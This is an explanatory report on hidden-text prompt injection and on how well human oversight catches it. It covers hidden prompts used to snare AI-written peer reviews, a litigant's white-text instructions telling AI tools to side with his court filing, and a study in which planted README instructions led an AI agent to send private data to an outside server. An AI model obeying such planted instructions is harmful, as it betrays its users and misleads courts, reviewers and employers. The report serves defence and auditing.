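NeurIPS used a similar method in 2026 to enforce its ban on uploading papers to chatbots. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports objections from several reviewers. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, wrote that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust peer review depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, said the trap might catch some bad reviews but would not solve the larger problems, and that people blame reviewers too much because they are "the visible point of failure".

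Auer also had a more practical objection, based on his own experience. He sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents when he reviews, and this made some of the hidden text in one paper visible. He assumed the authors had put it there to manipulate the review, and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew his objection to the paper only after he found similar text in a second one and saw a discussion of it on Reddit. Other reviewers may have rejected honest authors' work for the same reason. The organisers say they have told every reviewer who contacted them not to penalise the papers, but this does not help when a reviewer rejects a paper without contacting them.

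If the organisers have put hidden text in every paper, a reviewer's hidden-text detector will flag them all. The reviewer then can't tell from the flags which authors have added commands of their own.

Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and shared the method with NeurIPS, calls hidden prompts "viable and feasible". He says researchers gave the ICML effort "overwhelming support" because they were tired of colleagues who pasted in AI-generated reviews without doing any work. This is his own impression, and nobody appears to have surveyed reviewers about it. But ICML's results support his claim that the method works, at least against careless reviewers.

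ICML's error rate may not apply to NeurIPS. The Transmitter quotes telltale phrases such as "The claims of the paper", which an honest reviewer might well write. Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If the phrases were also the same, the ICML calculation no longer holds, because it requires phrases to be chosen at random separately for each paper. However, the phrases may have differed while the wording around them stayed the same. The NeurIPS organisers declined to give details, saying this would make the method less effective.

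## When reviewers notice hidden text and when they do not

Sören Auer found hidden text in a paper only because he had converted the PDF to Word. In July 2026, a judge in Connecticut found hidden instructions to AI in two court filings because they had more white space than he expected.

### The judge who noticed the white space

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, was suing New York Bariatric Group in the Connecticut Superior Court. A clerk had refused his request for a default, a ruling against a party that fails to respond as the rules require. On 24 July he filed another motion for default. According to the decision quoted in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026), the motion contained tiny white text instructing any AI model that might process it to agree with the filing and work towards reversing the clerk's refusal. The text appeared under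 the heading and again at the end, and a second filing that day contained a shorter version.

Judge Walter Spader explained the discovery in an order of 31 July, writing that the two filings "seemed to have extra 'white space' apart from other pleadings of the plaintiff", as quoted in 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. The law firm Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) says Spader was reviewing the case on paper at the time. 404 Media credits "someone working for the court" with the discovery, but the order refers to "the Court", which usually means the judge. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, also name Spader. White text leaves no ink on a printout, so the paper could have shown him only the gaps, and someone had to examine the electronic file to read the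 words.

The hidden text had no effect on the case. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* reports that Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review or decide filings, and that Spader denied the motion after reading a printed copy. He is not opposed to AI in general. In excerpts quoted in Berman's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, he mentions using Google's Gemini to translate a Brazilian decision and a Westlaw AI tool to check his legal authorities.

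Spader punished the attempt because the text targeted any tool that a reader, including the other side's lawyers, might use. He compared it to a private message to the judge that the opponent can neither see nor answer. Connecticut had adopted a rule on AI in court filings only weeks earlier, but it deals with false output, such as invented citations, so he relied on the court's general power to protect its proceedings and on the duty to be honest with the court.

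The court's order had warned Elliott about concealed text, but he then hid white text in three more filings, two of them on the morning of the 4 August hearing. One contained nonsense, another a greeting in which he hoped the reader could not see it, and the third a link to a SpongeBob video. None of the three contained an instruction to an AI. At the hearing, Elliott said that he had been auditing the court's use of AI and that the later messages were a joke.

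Two days later, Spader revoked Elliott's right to file electronically, so he must now bring paper copies to the clerk's office. *When the Filing Talks to the Machine* (Kumar and Kumar, 2026) quotes Spader's view that a first offence might have earned a "no harm, no foul" sanction, but that repeating it after a warning required a firmer one. Spader still considered this "the narrowest measure that reliably addresses the conduct", since Elliott can continue his case. The legal blog Alston Privacy expects the measure to prevent further prompt injections because they are an inherently digital tactic. Elliott objected, telling 404 Media that the clerk scans paper filings, so light-grey text could still end up in the electronic record. He may be right, but text dark enough for a scanner to pick up would leave some ink on the page, even if a reader overlooked it.

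His defence that the text was an audit is weaker. He argued that either no AI would process the filing and nobody would ever find the text, or an AI would process it and its use would be revealed. In fact, a person found the text and no AI was involved. The text also fails Lin's test for a real trap, because an AI that obeyed it would have helped its author.

In a single test, 404 Media also gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked it to decide the case. ChatGPT ruled against Elliott. When the reporters asked about prompt injection, it replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it.

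Spader had several advantages that a recruiter or moderator usually lacks. He could compare the filing with others by the same person, whereas a recruiter normally has one résumé from each applicant. The hidden text was also long and appeared more than once, so it took up noticeable room. A short list of skills in one-point type would not. Robert Ward, a lawyer, advises litigators to confirm that white space is empty (Ward, 2026, *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines—literally*). This advice is sensible for filings like Elliott's, but a manipulated font leaves no white space to check. We also can't infer from one discovery how many similar filings other judges have missed.

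In the Brazilian case that Spader had translated, two lawyers hid white text in a petition to a labour court that used AI to process filings. Kumar and Kumar report that the court's software caught and blocked the text. According to Bush and Gray, the court fined the lawyers 10% of the value of the claim and referred them for discipline.

### Planted instructions in plain sight

People can also overlook fully visible instructions. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in README files, which introduce a software project and explain how to install it. A planted sentence might present uploading a private file as a routine installation step. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, sent private data to an outside server in up to 85% of trials.

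For the part of the study on human readers, 15 people each received three of these files, for a total of 45 questionnaires. The planted instructions were ordinary readable sentences. Kao and colleagues asked participants to identify any sentences that needed to be clarified, revised or removed, but did not mention security because they wanted to know what people would notice during a normal review.

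No participant identified a planted instruction as suspicious. In 24 of the questionnaires, participants mentioned nothing abnormal, and in 18 they complained only about grammar or awkward wording. In the remaining three, they said vaguely that something might be inappropriate or dangerous, but did not point to the instruction.

This does not show that people can't recognise such instructions. The participants were looking for unclear writing, and a well-written malicious instruction is clear. Someone who read each sentence and asked "Would I do this on my own computer?" might have done much better. Kao and colleagues also do not specify whether the instructions were in the README itself or in a linked file, which participants might not have opened.

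The sample was small too. All 15 participants came from one European university and were between 23 and 30 years old. Even if 18% of such readers would normally notice a planted instruction, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that none of the 15 did. The 45 questionnaires add little certainty, because a person who misses the first instruction is probably more likely to miss the next two. The true detection rate could therefore be well above zero, but it is unlikely to be high when nobody has told the readers what to look for.

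### Thirty-two essays about Madagascar

Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University in Mississippi, used white text to catch students who had a chatbot write their answers. According to TechSpot's *Professor's invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm* (2026), he posted a midterm online with a question that asked students to compare the Industrial Revolution with the digital age. In white text, he told any AI assistant to mention Madagascar in a random, unrelated way.

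Madagascar appeared in 32 of the 35 answers. One read "Madagascar wore a toaster to a basketball game", according to IBTimes UK's *Professor Goes Viral After Hidden AI Trap Exposes 32 ChatGPT Cheaters*. Gibson had expected ten cases at most. He gave the 32 students no credit for that part of the exam, showed them the hidden text and invited appeals. Only two contested the result.

Gibson changed one student's grade. HBCU Gameday's *At Alcorn State, AI isn't the enemy, students misusing it is* (2026) reports that her device was in dark mode, which kept the hidden text from appearing. This is puzzling, because a dark background would normally make white text easier to see. Gibson's trap depended on every student having a white screen. If this student did see the instruction, she might have followed it as part of the question.

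The students who were caught had at least one good chance to notice, and probably two. A chatbot usually displays pasted text in its own colours, so the white instruction should have become readable once they pasted the question. The reply then contained an absurd sentence. The share of AI users who missed or ignored the problem was about nine in ten if the three remaining students also used AI but deleted the sentence, and 100% if those three wrote their own answers.

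The economist Géza Sebestyén points out in an article for the Hungarian site Infostart that these figures come from Gibson's own account, not a controlled experiment. Dagens' *Professor's secret AI trap catches 32 students* notes that nobody has independently examined the students' files, and that the word does not show which chatbot they used or whether it wrote the whole answer. Students in a hurry also differ from professional reviewers. Gibson easily found the sentences because he knew which word to look for and 32 of the 35 answers contained it.

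### Rare targets

Someone who checks an AI filter's results has a much harder task than Gibson. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, as in hireEZ's data, a recruiter will on average open 99 clean ones for each manipulated one. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see.

*Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In an imitation of airport baggage screening, 12 people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the participants got used to finding nothing and gave up the search sooner.

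Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that people were seeing many of the rare targets but pressing "no" out of habit. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, they let participants correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses on rare targets disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) gave people the same chance in a harder baggage search. They still missed rare targets more often, so hasty key presses can't explain the whole effect.

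Experts at work also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later judged the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. Prevalence may not account for the whole difference, because a special session differs from a working day in other ways, and people who know they are in a study may concentrate harder.

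An earlier radiology experiment seems to contradict this, but it measured something different. *Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (Gur and colleagues, 2003) varied the share of abnormal chest images from 2% to 28% and found no significant effect on accuracy. Accuracy here meant how well readers could separate abnormal images from normal ones, regardless of how cautious they were. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that rarity mainly makes people demand stronger evidence before they say "yes", though they can still tell the two kinds of picture apart.

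This can be reasonable. Someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should flag an item with a suspicious sign only if

P(sign | manipulated) / P(sign | clean) > (1 − p) / p

where p is the prevalence of manipulation. Suppose an odd gap at the end of a résumé is 20 times as common in manipulated résumés as in clean ones. If half of all résumés are manipulated, the right-hand side is 1 and the recruiter should flag the gap. If 1% are, the right-hand side is 99. The chance that this résumé is manipulated is then only about 17%, so the recruiter will usually be right to let it pass. But the rule treats both kinds of mistake as equally costly. A false alarm might cost a recruiter a minute with the file, while a miss can cost a better candidate the job.

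Rarity has a similar effect on people who handle email. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking the Human*, gave participants 300 emails to deal with, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, depending on the group. An attack was most likely to succeed in the 1% group.

Reviewers will miss text that leaves no visible trace, however common it is. How common an attack is does matter when it leaves a faint sign, such as Elliott's white space or a slight grain in a photograph. Experiments that use many altered items will tend to overestimate how well people notice such signs at work. In Redgrave and Czajka's survey, for example, four out of five bird pictures were altered.

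Practice can help. Wolfe and colleagues gave people short sessions with frequent targets and told them after each answer whether it was right. When the participants went back to searching for rare targets, they remained more willing to report one.

### Deferring to the machine

A reviewer who knows the filter's decision may also tend to accept it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, either by following its bad advice or by overlooking a problem because it raised no alarm. A successful attack on a filter can benefit from both errors, since the filter recommends the manipulated item and gives no warning.

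In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured the second kind. Students all monitored the same gauges in a simple flight simulation, and some also had an automated aid that usually alerted them to important events. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to report, compared with 97% of the same events for students without it.

In 2025, University of Washington researchers reported an experiment on hiring. They recruited 528 people online, showed them a job description and five candidates, and asked them to choose three to interview. Two white men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men were equally qualified. The fifth candidate lacked the qualifications and was included to disguise the purpose of the study. Names and details such as membership of a student union indicated each candidate's race. The study covered 16 jobs, from computer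 systems analyst to housekeeper.

Participants first chose candidates without advice, then with recommendations that the researchers had written to imitate an AI's. Without advice, or with neutral advice, they picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured either group, participants favoured that group too. When the advice was severely biased, recommending candidates of only one race, they followed it about 90% of the time. Bias fell by 13% when participants began with an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious preferences.

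These participants gave up little by following the advice, because the four main candidates were equally good. So the experiment can't show that people would accept someone who plainly lacked a required certificate. It is closer to a case where an applicant meets the minimum requirements but reaches the shortlist because of skills listed in hidden text.

Experts will also follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard risk categories, each shown with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced readers chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced readers did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but they still chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

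Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people often stopped using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was more accurate than they were. A recruiter who has caught the filter in several errors may likewise start to question its choices. But hidden text can produce errors that look like good recommendations, so the recruiter may never notice them.

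### The law's reliance on human oversight

Employers already present human review as a safeguard. Kyra Wilson, who led the University of Washington study, cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that filter job applications or help judges research facts and law.

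Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for signs of malfunction, and override its output or stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of what the article calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system, especially one that makes recommendations. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

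These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for hiring systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

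Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that over-reliance also depends on a system's design and the circumstances of its use, which a duty to make people aware of the bias does not adequately address. Wilson's team reached a similar conclusion about hiring. Participants may have recognised that the severe recommendations were biased, but this was not enough to cancel the effect.

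Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He compared 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms with research on how people behave, and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. He also thinks the policies can do harm, because the presence of a human makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and lets the agency or supplier blame that person when something goes wrong. He therefore argues that an agency should have to show that an algorithm is suitable, and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

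The best reply is that the research shows how oversight fails under bad conditions, and that those conditions can be improved. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) proposes four requirements for an effective overseer: enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and the right intentions for the job. Spader met all four in Elliott's case. He decided the motion himself, had the other filings for comparison and was not working from an AI's summary. He also recognised a trick that, as far as he could find, no American court had dealt with before. Giving up human review would mean losing that ability to respond to the unexpected.

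A recruiter who sees only the printed page and the AI's score doesn't meet the second requirement, however well trained or conscientious they are. Article 14 could be read as requiring employers to fix this, since an overseer can't detect a malfunction without the relevant information. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems themselves to resist manipulation, and it specifically mentions inputs designed to make a model err.

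But neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so Green's demand for evidence is still justified even if one accepts the reply. An employer could meet that demand by planting a few résumés that list skills in hidden text among the real ones and counting how many its reviewers find.

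## What a spot check can and cannot show

Suppose an employer plants ten résumés with skills hidden in them among the real ones, and its recruiters find none of the ten. Training or more time might help if the recruiters overlooked something visible on the page, but not if there was nothing visible to find.

### When both versions look the same

Hidden text can be added to a résumé without changing how the page looks. A recruiter who checks only the page's appearance is then as likely to flag the original as the altered copy, because anything on the page that would make them flag one would also make them flag the other.

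Let p be the prevalence of manipulation, s the reviewer's sensitivity (the probability of flagging a manipulated item) and f the probability of flagging a clean one. The chance that a flagged item is manipulated is

P(manipulated | flagged) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

When s equals f, the result is p. A recruiter who flags 5% of résumés on a hunch will catch 5% of the manipulated ones by luck. But if 1% of all the résumés are manipulated, then on average so are 1% of the flagged ones. Checking 100,000 résumés instead of 100 would produce about 5,000 flags, but a flagged résumé would still be no more likely than any other to be manipulated.

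Applicants who hide text might also differ from others in visible ways, such as education, but in hireEZ's data these differences were too small to help a spot check.

The argument requires the clean and altered versions to appear identically to the reviewer. Invisible characters meet this condition on a rendered page, as long as the program draws nothing in their place. White text may not, since it can leave a gap like the one Judge Spader noticed. Pixel changes meet it only roughly, because the altered values are on the reviewer's screen. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, people answered correctly 51% of the time when the changes were very faint. A reviewer who flagged 52% of altered pictures and 50% of clean ones would get the same score.

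One such verdict provides almost no evidence of whether a picture has been altered, but many independent verdicts on the same picture together could. It would take about 3,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the alteration, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the two pictures were identical on the screen, no number of people would be enough. The difference between these two cases hardly matters to an organisation with one reviewer per picture. It matters more with stronger changes, which trained observers often recognise.

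### The chance of at least one catch

Now suppose that a reviewer sometimes notices a real sign of tampering, and that a closer look at the file rules out any false alarms. A randomly chosen item leads to a catch with probability ps, because it has to be manipulated and the reviewer has to notice. The chance that n items produce no catch is (1 − ps)ⁿ, so

P(at least one catch) = 1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for a prevalence of 1%.

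| Sensitivity | 20 items | 100 items | 500 items | Items needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 63% | 99% | 299 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 39% | 92% | 598 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 10% | 39% | 2,995 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

A recruiter who opens 20 résumés will probably not open a manipulated one, however good their eyes are. People also miss more targets when targets are rare, so the sensitivity used in the formula should probably be lower than the figure from a training exercise with many planted items.

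Veterinarians use this calculation to decide how many animals to test for a disease. *A descriptive study of the prevalence of atypical and classical scrapie* applied it to a brain disease of sheep that affected about 0.65 in every 1,000 animals tested across 20 European countries. In a country with that prevalence, 4,092 tests would have a 7% chance of finding no case, even if the surveillance never missed an infected animal. If it missed half, the chance would be 26%.

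The formula also treats the items as independent, which they may not be. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains that cows from one herd tend to resemble each other, so a sample drawn from a few herds tells us less than its size suggests. The correction is the design effect,

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

where b is the number of animals from each herd and ρ measures how alike they are, with 0 for no resemblance. Résumés can cluster in the same way if, for example, an agency gives all its candidates a template that contains hidden text. If a recruiter checks ten résumés from each of ten agencies and ρ is 0.2, D is 2.8, and the 100 résumés are worth only about 36 independent ones.

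### What a clean sample proves

A reviewer who finds nothing can use the formula in reverse, to work out how much manipulation could still be there. If the prevalence were above

p_max = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s

a sample of n items would come out clean less than 5% of the time. This makes p_max a 95% upper bound. With perfect sensitivity it is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

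Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both of their detectors had judged clean and found no hidden text. The 95% upper bound on the share of these résumés with hidden text is therefore just under 3%, or about 1,800 résumés. The true number may well be close to zero, but the detectors had found only roughly 720 manipulated résumés, so this sample can't rule out that they missed more than twice as many as they caught. To show with the same confidence that the detectors had caught at least 90% of the manipulated résumés, Zhang and colleagues would have had to check about 2,300 of those judged clean without finding a miss.

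The bound of 3% also depends on how they checked the files. They compared the text extracted from each file with the rendered page, so their sensitivity was probably close to 1. At a sensitivity of 0.5, the bound would double to about 3,600 résumés. If they had looked only at the rendered pages, their sensitivity to text that leaves no trace there would have been zero, and the clean sample would have provided no evidence about such text.

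*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that this division by s remains valid if s is the lowest sensitivity the reviewer could have. Someone has to measure that minimum, for example with planted items. Without it, a spot check that finds nothing can't be used to set an upper limit on how common the attacks are.

The bound also rises quickly once the sample contains a relevant item. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's worked example, a filter sets aside 70,000 sentences and someone reads 300 of them. If none is relevant, then with 97.5% confidence the filter missed at most 853 relevant sentences. Finding one relevant sentence raises the bound to 1,287, and finding two raises it to 1,668.

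A manager who dislikes the result may be tempted to draw another sample. If 3% of a pool is manipulated and reviewers never miss, a sample of 100 has a 4.8% chance of coming out clean. But someone who can draw up to ten samples has a 39% chance of getting a clean one to report.

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, found a related problem in legal work, where teams often review documents until an estimate first reaches their target. In a simple case with a target of half the relevant documents and a test sample of ten, such a team would find only about 45% of them on average. An organisation should therefore fix the sample size and stopping rule in advance. If it uses the results to improve the filter, it needs a new sample to test the improved version.

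### Checking the decision instead

A decision check doesn't depend on seeing the attack, but people and AI filters also disagree about honest cases.

Suppose they ordinarily disagree on 10% of cases. Suppose also that 1% of cases are manipulated, and that people disagree with the filter on 80% of those. The total rate of disagreement is then

0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 80% = 10.7%

To detect the increase from the overall rate, the organisation needs a sample of

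n = (1.645 √(d₀(1 − d₀)) + 0.84 √(d₁(1 − d₁)))² / (d₁ − d₀)²

where d₀ is the ordinary rate and d₁ the rate with manipulation. The number 1.645 gives a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real increase. With rates of 10% and 10.7%, the answer is about 11,600 cases.

Even that is optimistic, since it assumes the organisation knows the ordinary rate exactly. If it has to estimate the rate from clean cases, it needs about 23,400 of them and the same number of new cases. A new recruiter or a harder vacancy could easily change the rate by more than 0.7 points.

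The 80% is also a high estimate for résumés, because many applicants who hide skills in them may be qualified anyway. If people disagreed with the filter on only 20% of manipulated cases, the total would rise to 10.1%, and detecting the increase would take about 560,000 cases.

Individual disagreements are more useful than the overall disagreement rate. Under the first set of assumptions, 1,000 cases produce about 107 disagreements, eight of which involve a manipulated file. Manipulated files therefore make up about 7.5% of the disagreements, compared with 1% of all cases. If someone examines the file behind every disagreement and can recognise manipulation there, the two steps together detect 80% of manipulated files. A check of 100 cases then has a 55% chance of catching at least one, while a check of appearance alone has no chance if the attack leaves no visible trace.

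This works only if someone does examine the files, instead of overruling the filter and moving on.

### Which pool to sample

Suppose that 10,000 people apply for a group of jobs, 100 of them use hidden text, and 60 of those 100 reach a shortlist of 500. Hidden text is then present in 1% of all résumés, 12% of those on the shortlist and 0.4% of the 9,500 rejected. If a recruiter always detects hidden text when checking a résumé that contains it, they need to check 24 résumés from the shortlist for a 95% chance of finding at least one with hidden text, compared with 299 from the whole pool.

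The gain for the decision check is even larger. If the other assumptions about disagreement also hold on the shortlist, the disagreement rate there is 18.4% instead of 10%, and fewer than 100 cases are enough to detect the increase. Using the shortlist doesn't help an appearance check when the two versions look the same, because 12% multiplied by a sensitivity of zero is zero.

A blocking filter leaves successful attacks thinly spread among the posts it lets through. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts are manipulated and the filter removes 500 posts, 40 of them manipulated. The other 60 make up about 0.6% of the 9,500 posts that remain. A moderator who recognized every manipulated post would have to check 473 of these posts for a 95% chance of finding one.

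Checking the shortlist can show who got in unfairly, but it can't put an upper limit on how many good applicants the filter rejected. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this with an argument like the one about identical pages. Suppose two groups of applicants produce the same shortlist, but none of the rejected applicants deserved a place in the first group and all of them did in the second. Checking the shortlist gives the same result for both groups, so the employer also has to read some of the rejected résumés.

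When 60 applicants jump onto a shortlist of fixed length, they push others down by at most 60 places, so the displaced applicants should be just below the cut. The employer is therefore more likely to find them by reading résumés 501 to 560 than by reading 60 rejected résumés at random. But this would miss good applicants whom the filter ranked near the bottom for some other reason. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest dividing the rejected items into groups, for example by the filter's score, and sampling more from the groups where errors seem likely. As long as the sample from every group is random, the results still give an upper bound for the whole pool.

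### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers already sample what software has rejected. In a lawsuit, one side may have to search millions of files for everything relevant and hand it over, and software often decides which files people read. An elusion test is a check of a random sample of the documents that nobody was going to read or hand over. Lewis and colleagues define elusion as

elusion = FN / (FN + TN)

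where FN is the number of relevant documents in the discarded pool and TN the number of irrelevant ones. In O2COOL v. Deal Genius, a court order of January 2023 required Deal Genius to review a sample of the documents that certain of O2COOL's search queries had missed, according to FindLaw.

An elusion test checks the software's decisions to discard documents. A lawyer reads a sample of the discarded documents and decides whether each one is relevant, without looking for tampering. If hidden text had caused the software to discard one of the sampled contracts, the lawyer would still see from the visible page that it was relevant.

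*There is no one size fits all sample size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, explains that these tests are popular partly because relevant documents are often rare, so a random sample of the whole collection would have to be very large to contain enough of them. Many early tests used exactly 2,399 documents, which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls an "odd fixation". A sample of that size estimates elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence.

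In a discarded pool of four million documents, a margin of error of two percentage points amounts to 80,000 documents. The margin is narrower when the sample contains few relevant documents, but it still applies to elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, and not to recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review finds. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) complains that vendors and commentators blur this difference and so grossly exaggerate how accurately samples can measure recall.

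An elusion test also misses human reviewers' mistakes. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates this with an invented collection of five million documents.

| Pool | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant in pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Read and marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
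| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

Sampling only the unread pool and trusting the reviewers' marks on the rest gives a recall of 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three pools gives 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. Most of the relevant documents that were missed are ones that a reviewer read and wrongly marked irrelevant.

Real cases show similar gaps. In a June 2026 study, the law firm Redgrave measured the recall of one review in two ways. A sample of the software's discards contained no relevant documents, which gave a recall of 100%. An expert who judged a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the review had classified each document, arrived at 64%. In the Insulin Pricing and Uber lawsuits, the courts rejected plans to use only an elusion sample and required samples from all three pools. Douglas Forrest, who wrote the ACEDS article, works for an electronic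 evidence company and has advised plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, but the two recall figures in his example do follow from its numbers.

An employer with an AI filter has three pools of applicants: those the filter rejected, those the filter passed but a recruiter turned down, and those who passed both. If the recruiter wrongly turns down someone the filter passed, a sample of the filter's rejections won't reveal the mistake.

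### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lawyer can usually tell whether a discarded document is relevant by reading it, but an employer who reads a rejected résumé learns only whether the applicant looks promising. As *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out, an employer must hire someone to see how well they do the job, and a bank must make a loan to find out whether the borrower repays it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem because the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes.

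In medicine, a version of this problem is called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that a test can look more or less accurate than it is if only some patients get the definitive examination. If doctors send only patients who test positive for that examination, nobody learns how many ill people tested negative.

Hiring records are therefore a poor test of an AI filter. If everyone hired from the shortlist does well, the filter may have chosen the best applicants, or it may have passed people with hidden skills who turned out to be adequate and rejected others who would have been excellent. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve. The problem is worse when the people who made the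 decisions knew things that the records leave out. For example, a judge may see more in the courtroom than *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes an algorithm can get from the file.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) offers a partial remedy. If similar cases go to several people with different standards, one person will accept some cases that another would reject, and their outcomes become visible. This works less well when one AI filter screens every applicant first, because the applicants it rejects never reach a recruiter. The employer could get some of the missing outcomes by interviewing, and perhaps hiring, a few rejected applicants chosen at random, but this would cost far more than reading a discarded document.

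*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists content moderation and hiring among the fields with selective labels. A platform that removes a post never learns how people would have reacted to it. But a moderator can usually tell from the text whether a post broke the rules, so in this respect moderation is closer to legal review than to hiring.

Appeals and user reports don't give the platform a random sample, though. Appeals come from people whose posts the filter removed, so they miss successful attacks, which the filter let through. User reports can include those posts, but only if someone who saw them objected. Abuse in a group whose members enjoy it may never be reported. A moderator who knows the language and reads a random sample of the posts that got through has a chance of finding such abuse.

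## Checks that compare the reviewer's view with the model's

A recruiter who sees only the page can't find skills hidden invisibly in a résumé, however many résumés they open. Software can help by making the model's input match what the recruiter sees, or by showing where the two differ.

### Cleaning the text

The easiest remedy is to clean the text before the model receives it. A program can delete invisible characters, replace homoglyphs with ordinary letters and undo reordering. This can prevent many errors. In a test in *Antares-Smaug* (2026), inserting a zero-width space after every character made a model fail 72% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

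*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) measured how cleaning text affects AI-text detectors. One detector wrongly attributed 98.5% of human-written texts to AI when they contained zero-width characters, but only 1.0% after cleaning. Some published attacks therefore look strong mainly because the researchers tested them on uncleaned text.

Removing every suspicious character would damage ordinary writing. Wen and colleagues explain that the zero-width non-joiner keeps apart two characters that would otherwise join. Persian writers use it inside many words, for example between a verb and its prefix. Several Indic scripts need joiners to select the right form of a letter cluster. A family emoji is often several people linked by zero-width joiners, so deleting the joiners splits it into separate people. Arabic and Hebrew texts sometimes need direction marks to keep an English name or a punctuation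 mark in the right place.

Boucher and colleagues suggest handling direction controls by working out the order in which a screen would show the characters, then giving the model the characters in that order. An account number stored as 4321 but displayed as 1234 then reaches the model as 1234. Backspaces and other deletion controls are easier to handle because they are rarely useful in text.

Homoglyphs are the hardest to clean. *Attacking Only Half the Data* compared Unicode's long list of look-alike characters with the researchers' own shorter table. The full list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, and the short table removed 61.8%. But the full list also altered 15% of clean documents, compared with 3% for the table, and made four of nine detectors flag more human writers. The full list is meant for spotting names that look alike, so it merges characters that a text has to keep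 distinct, such as the digit 1 and a lowercase L.

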